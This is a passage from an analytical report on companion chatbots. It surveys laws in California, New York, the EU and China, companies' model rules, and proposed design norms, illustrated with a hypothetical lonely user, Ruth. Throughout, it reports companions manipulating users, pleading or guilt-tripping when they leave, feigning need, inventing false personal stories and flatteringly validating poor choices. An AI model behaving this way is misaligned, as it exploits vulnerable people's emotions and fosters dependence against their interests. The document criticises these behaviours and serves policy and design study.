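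The definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers general-purpose assistants as well as apps such as Replika. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but ChatGPT has many other uses. It also exempts some voice-activated speakers if they don't sustain a relationship or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". Paro elicits such responses very well, but the law would not cover it because it has no language interface.

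The law gives operators these main duties:

- They must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
- They must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.
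- They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- From July 2027, they must report each year on their crisis referrals and protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. No clause forbids an operator from encouraging dependence. If Ruth says goodnight and a chatbot replies that it hates the quiet, it breaks none of these rules, because she is an adult who knows it is software.

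An earlier draft might have covered that reply. It had two rules that the final law does not contain. According to a California Legislature analysis, one required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The other targeted variable rewards, which arrive at unpredictable times or after an unpredictable number of actions, as on a slot machine. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading*, on the version of 3 July 2025, still described the target as engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally.

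The legislature also narrowed the disclosure requirement. The earlier draft required operators to notify users of any age at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours. The final text does not require any notice for an adult who could not reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person.

Under the draft rule, courts would have had to decide which kinds of encouragement counted, because a chatbot also encourages a response when it asks a sensible follow-up question or reminds a user to report back after seeing his doctor. Removing the rule avoided this problem but left SB 243 without any provision on the behaviour that lawmakers had set out to address. The law preserves other legal duties, so someone harmed by a manipulative companion could still try a product-liability claim like Garcia's.

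California added more rules in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). Session limits address dependence more directly than notices do, because they regulate time spent. But time spent is an imperfect measure of dependence, since a child who uses a companion for ten minutes a day can still be distressed about it, while another can spend two hours on a story without becoming attached to any of its characters.

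### New York, the European Union and China

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, shortly before California's. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours during a long interaction. The law covers users of all ages. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

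New York's law defines a companion more narrowly than California's does. A system must simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, and asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt. These are some of the behaviours that build a bond, but the law uses them only to decide which products need a notice and a crisis protocol, so a covered companion may still ask such questions.

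The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing Dautenhahn's concern. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, does not name companion chatbots, but it prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, where significant harm is likely.

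This resembles the fourth British principle of robotics, which opposed using the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. The article covers effects as well as intentions, so a company could not escape the rule on vulnerability just by showing that it did not intend its companion to plead with users. But significant harm would be hard to prove. The trials that measured well-being over a month found small average effects, and losing ten minutes at bedtime would not count as significant harm. A recently bereaved man might also struggle to show that grief is a "specific social situation", even though it may make him more vulnerable than many people whose age or disability the article covers.

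Under the same Act's timetable, Article 50 has required providers since August 2026 to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. Kirk and colleagues' participants knew from the start that they were interacting with AI, and some still came to think that AI might have feelings.

China's internet regulator addressed dependence most directly, in draft measures on humanlike interactive services that it published for comment in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or induce addiction. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over a conversation when a user expresses suicidal intent. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship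 services.

One clause in the draft would require emotional companionship services to provide an easy way to leave and forbid them from obstructing a user who wanted to go. A provider could argue that a reply that makes Ruth feel guilty obstructs nothing, because it does not lock her in, but the clause at least covers the moment when she says goodbye. The draft's rule on design goals has the opposite weakness to the EU's, because it depends on what a provider intended, and a model may learn to produce pleas without anyone choosing that goal.

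The table shows what each text regulates.

| Text | Disclosure | Crisis response | Age | Time spent | Inducing dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Yes | Extra duties for known minors | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | No |
| New York's companion law | At the start and every three hours | Yes | No | No limit | No |
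| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Unless obvious | No | Bars harmful exploitation of age | No | Only through manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm |
| China's December 2025 draft | Yes | Yes, with human takeover | Guardian's consent and a mode for minors | Reminder after two hours | Yes, as a design goal |

Other rules cover companion AI only in part. A Utah law in force since May 2025 requires chatbots that offer something like mental-health therapy to disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers services where people make chatbots and share them with other users. That Act concerns illegal content and material harmful to children, so a companion could comply with it and still urge an adult every night to keep talking.

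In October 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The order covers the commercial motive that De Freitas describes, but it only requires the companies to provide answers.

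### What the companies tell their models

Some companies have written rules on dependence that go further than most of these laws. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has included a section on respecting users' real-world ties since October 2025. Under it, the assistant should support users' connections to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion, and should avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

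Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. It says Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The constitution compares this with a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend does them good, not because they feel compelled to. This is very close to what Dautenhahn's companion paradigm requires, if emotional needs count among the needs a machine may serve.

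The constitution also forbids Claude to manipulate users against their interests, for example by exploiting their emotions or creating false urgency. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot override this rule. Neither company's document prohibits attachment.

Besides ending open-ended chat for minors, Character.AI announced steps in 2026 to direct users to help when they mention suicide or self-harm, monitor conversations more closely and let users block one another, according to Giella. None of these measures limits what a character can say to keep an adult talking.

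A company's written rule is weak evidence of how its model behaves. The ChatGPT-based companion raised the possibility that a student would stop talking to it once his life improved. That is roughly what OpenAI's document discourages, though the conversation may have taken place before OpenAI added the section. The attachment that Anthropic's researchers found among some Claude users doesn't show that Claude broke Anthropic's rules, because people can become attached to an assistant that does nothing to encourage it. A proper test would examine Claude's replies, for instance when a lonely user says goodbye or mentions a new friend.

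Evidence about Character.AI is similarly thin. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour described in the Kentucky complaint and could not. This is mildly encouraging, because the company had added safety measures since the 2025 conversations in the complaint. But one journalist's test cannot show how the characters respond to someone who has talked to them every night for a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also rewrite their documents whenever they like. The states worry that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's restrictions, but any company can reverse a voluntary rule without changing owners, for example if it starts to lose customers because of the rule.

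## Design norms for companion chatbots, tested against the evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models not to encourage unhealthy reliance, but designers still have to decide, for example, what a companion should say when a user logs off, or whether it should mention that the user has stopped talking about their friends. Researchers have proposed more specific rules, mostly based on users' accounts of what had gone wrong, but have hardly tested them on users.

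### Where the norms come from

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, drew up the CARE guidelines for teenagers' companions. They read 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by users who disclosed that they were 13 to 17. The name stands for four principles:

- Comprehensive needs: designers should expect teenagers to bring loneliness and distress to a product that a company sells as entertainment.
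- Attachment-awareness: designers should not assume that a teenager has supportive parents or friends, or brush off an attempt at closeness with an impersonal message.
- Respectful empathy: a chatbot should be supportive but honest about not being human.
- Ease of exit: conversations should have natural stopping points, and users should be able to save one and return to it later.

In their larger Reddit study, Namvarpour and colleagues turned these principles into more detailed rules. For example, a companion should never express jealousy or neediness when a user leaves, and users should be able to delete what it remembers. They suggest enforcing the rules with a "companion harness", software around the language model that would control its memory and check its replies before the user sees them. They have not tested the rules or the harness on users.

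Chen and Hiniker's advice, which is also untested, draws on their 16 interviews. They recommend that companions let users leave, match a user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, and behave as people do in healthy relationships.

Only one design has had anything like a trial. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes Gumi, a companion with an invented life of its own, and Relic, the software that controls what Gumi may remember and say. Relic checks for signs of dependency, such as a user treating Gumi as the only one who matters. It then instructs Gumi, without giving the reason, to limit its warmth, send fewer unprompted messages, and avoid suggesting that the relationship is exclusive or making the user feel guilty after an absence. Other controls limit the burden on the user. By default, Gumi follows up on a topic only once, and a scheduled check-in can end without a message,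 for instance during quiet hours.

Verì and one other adult each used Gumi on Telegram for about a month in the summer of 2026. They rated its naturalness weekly on a scale from 0 to 5, and Verì's median rating was 5 while the other participant's was 3. Neither showed signs of dependency, so the pilot didn't test the controls for dependency, which matter most here.

The table separates evidence that a problem exists from tests of the proposed remedy.

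| Norm | Evidence of the problem | Test of the remedy on users |
|---|---|---|
| Show no need, jealousy or distress | Short experiments, interviews and posts | Partial: a month-long trial reduced simulated emotion along with humour and other cues |
| Let users leave | Short randomised experiments | Neutral farewells in the same experiments |
| Don't measure success by time spent | Mostly correlations | None |
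| Give help that lasts | Individual accounts | None over months |
| Support human ties without nagging | Surveys and one large trial | None of the proposed prompts |
| Be truthful about being a machine | Posts, interviews and a month-long trial | Telling users that they were talking to AI did not stop some from coming to believe it has feelings |
| Warn users and preserve continuity | Accounts of grief | None |

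### Show no need, jealousy or distress

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends this norm for a reason very close to Dautenhahn's. If companions don't seem vulnerable or afraid, users can save their emotional resources for relationships "where care and protection serve genuine needs". The paper quotes a Replika user who suddenly felt that the companion's existence depended on them, and who put off talking to it while worrying about what would happen to it if they could never log in again. A companion that truthfully said it felt no distress when offline might have spared them this.

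A companion chatbot should not make users responsible for its apparent feelings, especially when they want to leave. This norm could take away something people value, since the women who fussed over the robot Alice seemed to enjoy having someone to look after. But a chatbot can still answer a kind question lightly without asking for more kindness. It can also play a jealous vampire for a user who asks for one, as long as it drops the jealousy when the user wants to end the conversation.

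### Let users leave

A companion chatbot can keep a user talking without seeming distressed. When a man told his companion that it had cheered him up, it asked him to tell it more, or to let it "sweet-talk" him for a while. Chen and Hiniker found that companions ended nearly every exchange with a follow-up question, which people in loving relationships don't do.

This norm has the best evidence of the seven, because the farewell experiments compared manipulative replies with neutral ones. They covered only single goodbyes, though, and people also end whole relationships. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined posts about such endings in five Reddit communities. People who had ended the relationship themselves wrote with more sense of closure than those whose companion had changed or disappeared. The people who chose to leave were probably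 readier for it to end, so choice may explain only part of the difference. Leaving by choice can also hurt. One married man, who deleted an app because he was spending more and more time in its fantasy world, wrote that he felt empty afterwards.

A companion that never tried to keep anyone talking might let a suicidal user log off. The norm therefore has to allow it to ask, for the user's sake, whether they are safe, even if this delays the end of the conversation.

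Poonsiriwong and colleagues also propose that the companion suggest an ending once the user has made progress, for instance by contacting a friend despite social anxiety. In their mock-up, it says that the things the user practised "leave with you, not with me". This could backfire, because a user who learns that mentioning a friend prompts a farewell may stop mentioning friends. It seems safer to make leaving easy and let the user choose when to go.

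### Don't measure success by time spent

A long conversation can mean that a companion is helping or that the user finds it hard to stop. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, suggests that session length is a poor warning sign. How often people use a chatbot and how their behaviour changes may be more useful. Companies looking for signs of dependence should therefore compare each user's current behaviour with their past behaviour. Ten visits a day may be more concerning for someone who made two a day last month than for someone who has always made ten.

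Kirk and colleagues found people who wanted an AI more while liking it less, so behaviour can mislead us about what people value. Surveys can mislead too, and defenders of engagement measures can argue that behaviour is the better guide because people answer surveys with what they think they ought to say.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* proposes tracking signs of social withdrawal, along with any mention of substantial sacrifices to protect the companion. This would reveal more than counting minutes of use, but software would have to search intimate conversations. It would be less intrusive to ask a sample of willing users every few months whether they are sleeping, seeing people and doing what they had hoped to do, though some of those doing worst wouldn't reply.

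### Give help that lasts after the conversation

Dautenhahn's companion robot had to be useful, and for a chatbot that means leaving users better able to deal with something after they close the app. Poonsiriwong and colleagues give the example of a user who is nervous about approaching a new friend at lunch. The user rehearses with a character in a clearly labelled role-play mode. The companion then ends the role-play and asks what the user learned and how they might use it.

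Agreement often feels more helpful than it is. A woman told her companion chatbot that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she began to trust it more and seek its judgement more often. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, validation was the only one of 15 design features whose effect on people's use differed significantly between those who felt dependent and those who didn't. One difference out of 15 is weak evidence, but it is consistent with her experience. Instead of agreement, the CARE guidelines suggest specific observations, such as pointing out that a user kept working on a difficult assignment.

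Few people want to work on improving themselves every evening, and a companion that turned every chat about football into a lesson would be tiresome. The norm is more reasonable for months of use than for single conversations.

### Support human ties without nagging

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes periodic prompts that encourage users to also discuss their concern with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. In the CARE guidelines, Namvarpour and colleagues prefer cues within the conversation to blunt notices. They cite research in which casual, non-judgemental nudges helped teenagers use social media more deliberately. Nobody has compared the two approaches in companion chatbots.

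In 18 of the 318 CARE posts, teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had new relationships or other priorities. One who had begun to spend more time with friends "didn't really feel the urge to use it anymore". That is a reason to help people find company, but it doesn't show that a reminder would do so, because these teenagers had already found some.

A reminder can also hurt. One person who donated their chats to Nguyen and colleagues' study told an AI companion that they felt sad to be venting to it because "it feels like I have no one else". Telling that person to call a friend would remind them that they feel they have no one to call. A companion can instead bring up someone the user has already mentioned, offer to help with a first message, and drop the subject if the user isn't interested. Gumi's limit of one follow-up is a sensible default here.

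### Be truthful about being a machine

The case for this norm rests more on honesty than on evidence that disclosure protects people. Namvarpour and colleagues read posts by teenagers who felt guilt and grief even though they knew their companions were artificial. The companion therefore has to be truthful in what it says about its own life and feelings, as well as in the notice at the start. This truthfulness probably matters most for lonely users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike.

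A chatbot's false stories about itself can comfort people. An autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that when he complained that his family didn't understand his autism, his companion replied that its own family had hated it for being autistic. He said this helped his mental health and made the $40 he paid worth it. An honest companion could have told him that many autistic people describe the same thing and offered to help him find some of them. That might have comforted him less at the time, but it could have led him to people who had been through it.

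Gumi is a harder case because its users know it is an AI with a fictional life, so the fiction is no more dishonest than a novel. But if Relic suspects dependency, it makes Gumi more distant without explanation, and Verì's rules forbid Gumi to reveal the reason. A user could easily conclude that they had done something wrong.

### Warn users and preserve continuity before major changes

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companies assess how an update will affect attached users, run the old and new models side by side for a while, and let people export their conversations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companies have a plan in place at launch for how a product would be shut down. The plan could include insurance to keep the service running, or a commitment to publish the code or hand it to a steward. There is good evidence that sudden changes distress people, but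 nobody has shown that these measures reduce the distress.

Exporting a chat history lets people keep a record of a lost companion, but it might also prolong their grief by giving them material for trying to restore it. People who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to repair it. One user repeatedly loaded saved conversations and letters into new systems, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. Companies should probably offer exports anyway, since the history belongs to the user, and say plainly that an export will not bring the companion back.

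Continuity can also strengthen the bond that makes a loss painful. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes that regulators cap how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because memory speeds up attachment. That might be a reasonable precaution for a new user, but for someone with two years of shared history, a new cap would be the sort of sudden change that this norm is meant to soften. Memory that users can inspect and delete is a fair compromise, though people who are already dependent may be the least likely to delete any.

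Some changes are urgent. If a model has started to encourage self-harm, for example, the company should fix that the same day, explain what it changed, and keep the companion's name, manner and memories the same as far as it can.

### When the chatbot is the only one someone talks to

The norms can conflict in a single reply. Suppose Ruth, the woman who lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot most evenings, tells it one night that it is the only one she really talks to.

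The chatbot could reply, "You're all I have too. Promise you won't get bored of me." Ruth would then feel she had to reassure it, and making a friend next month might feel like a betrayal.

It could also reply, "I am an AI and cannot replace human relationships. Please contact a friend or a mental health professional." This is truthful, doesn't suggest that the chatbot needs her, and directs her towards people. But it responds to something she confided with an impersonal disclaimer. Namvarpour and colleagues warn that rejecting people who look for closeness may deepen their isolation, and Ruth probably wouldn't have written the message if she had a friend she felt able to contact.

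A better reply would be, "Thank you for telling me. That sounds lonely. Has it been like this for a while, or did something change?" Ruth says her friend Dana moved away in the spring. They talk about Dana, and the chatbot asks whether Ruth would like help writing to her. Ruth says not tonight. The chatbot says that's fine, and they go back to the series she is watching.

Over the next two weeks she uses the app every evening. She writes to Dana, who answers, and they plan a visit. The chatbot has no reason to bring up how often she uses it, because she is getting some comfort during a lonely spell and the rest of her life is carrying on.

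By the fifth week Ruth also opens the app before work, at lunch and at two in the morning. She has cancelled on Dana twice because she was tired from talking to the chatbot past midnight. The chatbot should now say something, because her use has changed and conflicts with things she has said she wants. It should choose a calm moment and be specific: "You were looking forward to seeing Dana, and you've cancelled twice after late nights here. Is this how you want things to be?" Ruth may say that it's none of its business. The chatbot should accept that and not ask again until something changes, to avoid nagging her.

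In the eighth week she writes that she panicked when the app was down and that she can't answer an email without checking with the chatbot first. The chatbot should keep helping, but it can ask for her own draft before it comments, agree with her on a time to stop each night, and suggest that she tell Dana or a doctor what is going on. If she mentions suicide at any point, it should skip these steps, direct her to urgent human help, and keep replying while she gets that help.

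Under the plan for Verì's pilot, Relic would instead have suspended Gumi automatically at this stage if it had detected a dependency marker. That would take away Ruth's main source of comfort just after she had admitted how much she relied on it, and it would teach other users to hide their reliance. It also wouldn't give Ruth anyone else to talk to. Some of the teenagers in the CARE study repeatedly deleted Character.AI and reinstalled it whenever they felt low, which suggests that losing the app does little to address the reason for using it.

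Stopping suddenly isn't always a mistake. One person in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' data quit using strict rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character. But they had chosen the rules, with help from a non-romantic AI assistant, and they said that not staying alone with the problem mattered most.

No trial has compared these replies over several weeks. The evidence for the gradual approach comes from accounts of sudden loss and from the month-long trial in which the coldest chatbot left some people feeling worse after a goodbye. The gradual approach could fail with someone who repeatedly agrees to stop at eleven but keeps chatting past then.

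### Whether the norms are paternalistic

Ruth is an adult, and she might prefer the chatbot to Dana. The young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) felt that their AI relationships helped their mental health, and said that steady reassurance made them more confident and less anxious. Talking with a companion led one user in the Reddit data to realise that she was transgender. A designer who decided early on that such bonds were unhealthy could have harmed her.

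Most of the norms survive this objection because they restrict the company. A user loses no freedom when a companion stops pleading, tells the truth about itself or gives notice of an update. The objection has more force against the norm on human ties and against having the chatbot bring up a user's pattern of use, because both are meant to influence how someone lives.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* compares this problem to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Giving it satisfies the immediate wish but works against the smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Ruth has said both that she wants to keep talking and that she wants to see Dana, so a chatbot that acts only on the first wish isn't neutral. But it should rely on wishes she has expressed. If she says, after some thought, that she is happier this way and isn't neglecting anything she cares about,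 a company should not correct her.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by giving people confidence, whereas AI companions may weaken it by creating emotional dependence. It describes the evidence on the companions' effects as mixed, which is a reason for a chatbot to ask users questions instead of steering them.

Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, asks whether the autonomy argument extends to letting people marry an AI. Cheong thinks not, partly because such a relationship lasts only as long as the company allows it and the user keeps paying, which makes it more like a subscription than a marriage. Cheong still wants the law to protect people in these relationships. The same approach makes sense for design, where a company can respect Ruth's choice of companion and still owe her protection from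 its power over that companion.

### Whether comfort counts as usefulness

Dautenhahn's companion serves human needs, including relief from loneliness. An evening in which Ruth feels better has some value even if nothing else comes of it, just as a novel or a hot bath can be worthwhile without improving the rest of someone's week.

The harm can still outweigh that value. Some people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* spent more and more time with their companions and less on friends and offline activities. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) warns that if conversation is always available, reliably affirming and free of interpersonal demands, people may over time find it harder to keep up relationships that require patience and disagreement. This is plausible, but the trials so far haven't measured whether users become less patient with their friends.

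*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* counts a companion as harmful if people are worse off overall than they would be without it, or than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. A needy chatbot might leave Ruth better off than she would be alone and still harm her by this standard, if an equally comforting one would have let her sleep. Companies usually defend their products against the first comparison. The second is harder to pass, and a product can fail it even if the comfort it provides is real.

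### Practical reliance and its limits

Designing for usefulness doesn't prevent dependence, as the most reliant Claude users showed. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, one motive linked to feeling dependent was using chatbots "to help me and make my life easier", which is roughly the purpose of an assistant.

Reliance becomes a problem when someone loses an ability they want to keep or can't cope with an outage. Otherwise it can be harmless, as with the glasses and calendars people rely on all their lives. Writing Ruth's emails for her is quicker than commenting on her drafts, but commenting keeps her able to write. A man with a failing memory doesn't have that choice, and it would be absurd for a chatbot to try to wean him off reminders.

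### Caring for a machine as therapy or play

Being needed can itself benefit the user, so the first norm should not rule out the Tamagotchi or Paro, as it might seem to. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* mentions Pengu, an app in which two people look after a virtual pet together. Both take on Dautenhahn's caretaker role, and caring for the pet gives them something to share.

The paper also describes a kinder ending than the original Tamagotchi's death, which upset many children. In some later versions, a well-raised creature found a partner and left, so the care ended because the owner had succeeded. A companion's displays of need are easier to defend when the user can satisfy the need, when neglect has no consequences for the user outside the game, and when the maker doesn't charge for relief. A chatbot that displays anxiety at every goodbye fails the first condition, even if its users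 enjoy looking after it.

### Commercial pressure

A company that follows these norms may lose customers to one that doesn't. The loss may be smaller than executives fear, because needy farewells from chatbots put people off in the experiments, and relationship-seeking models became less engaging over a month.

How a company charges also matters. If it sells messages, it gains when a user's argument with the companion uses up the free ones. A flat subscription removes that incentive, but the company still gains if the companion talks someone out of cancelling. A care home or health service that bought companions for its residents or patients could pay for results, though it might also be tempted to use them to save on staff.

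Voluntary norms are therefore fragile, and rules that bind every competitor would be more durable. Chen and Hiniker point to the dating company Match Group, which sold subscriptions by sending messages that hinted at a stranger's interest. A permanent order now restricts deceptive advertising by the company and requires it to make cancellation simpler. A false "I miss you" from a companion chatbot is a similar tactic, though harder to trace to anyone's decision.

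### Children, people with dementia and isolated adults

For children, the paternalism objection is weak and the norms should be stricter. A children's companion shouldn't display need outside a clearly bounded game, and it shouldn't play a romantic partner. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, found that signs of behavioural addiction differed with the companion's role, and suggests stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic partner. Regulators would have to judge the role from conversations, because people also start romances with general-purpose assistants.

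Designers who adopt stricter norms still need to be careful about how they restrict a chatbot. In 17 of the CARE posts, teenagers said they had left Character.AI because its filters had made it dull or censored. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that the filters did nothing about the needs that had brought these teenagers to the app. They suggest explaining restrictions, involving teenagers in designing them, and offering anonymous peer groups. These groups would need good moderation, since unhappy teenagers can also make each other worse.

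Truthfulness is the hardest norm to apply when the user has dementia. A woman who takes the voice on her tablet for her sister may forget each correction within minutes and be upset again by the next. A companion shouldn't claim to be her sister, but it could ask what her sister was like instead of correcting her again. Relatives or staff should decide how it handles such moments, and check that she still gets visits. There is evidence that machines that seem to need care can soothe people with dementia, but it comes from robots like Paro, which don't speak. It would be rash to extend it to chatbots, because a confused resident who hears a voice say it is lonely might get out of bed at night to look for it.

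Isolated adults need much the same norms as everyone else, but the norm on human relationships must fit their circumstances. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* notes that people can be lonely because of stigma, disability, where they live or unpredictable working hours. Suggesting that a night-shift worker see more people is useless without a workable option, such as a group that meets at noon. Poonsiriwong and colleagues concede that designing companions as a bridge to human relationships "assumes destinations that may not exist for all users".

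Continuity matters most for users who have nobody else to talk to. A dependency detector is also most likely to flag these users, so a rule that automatically suspends the companion would harm them most.
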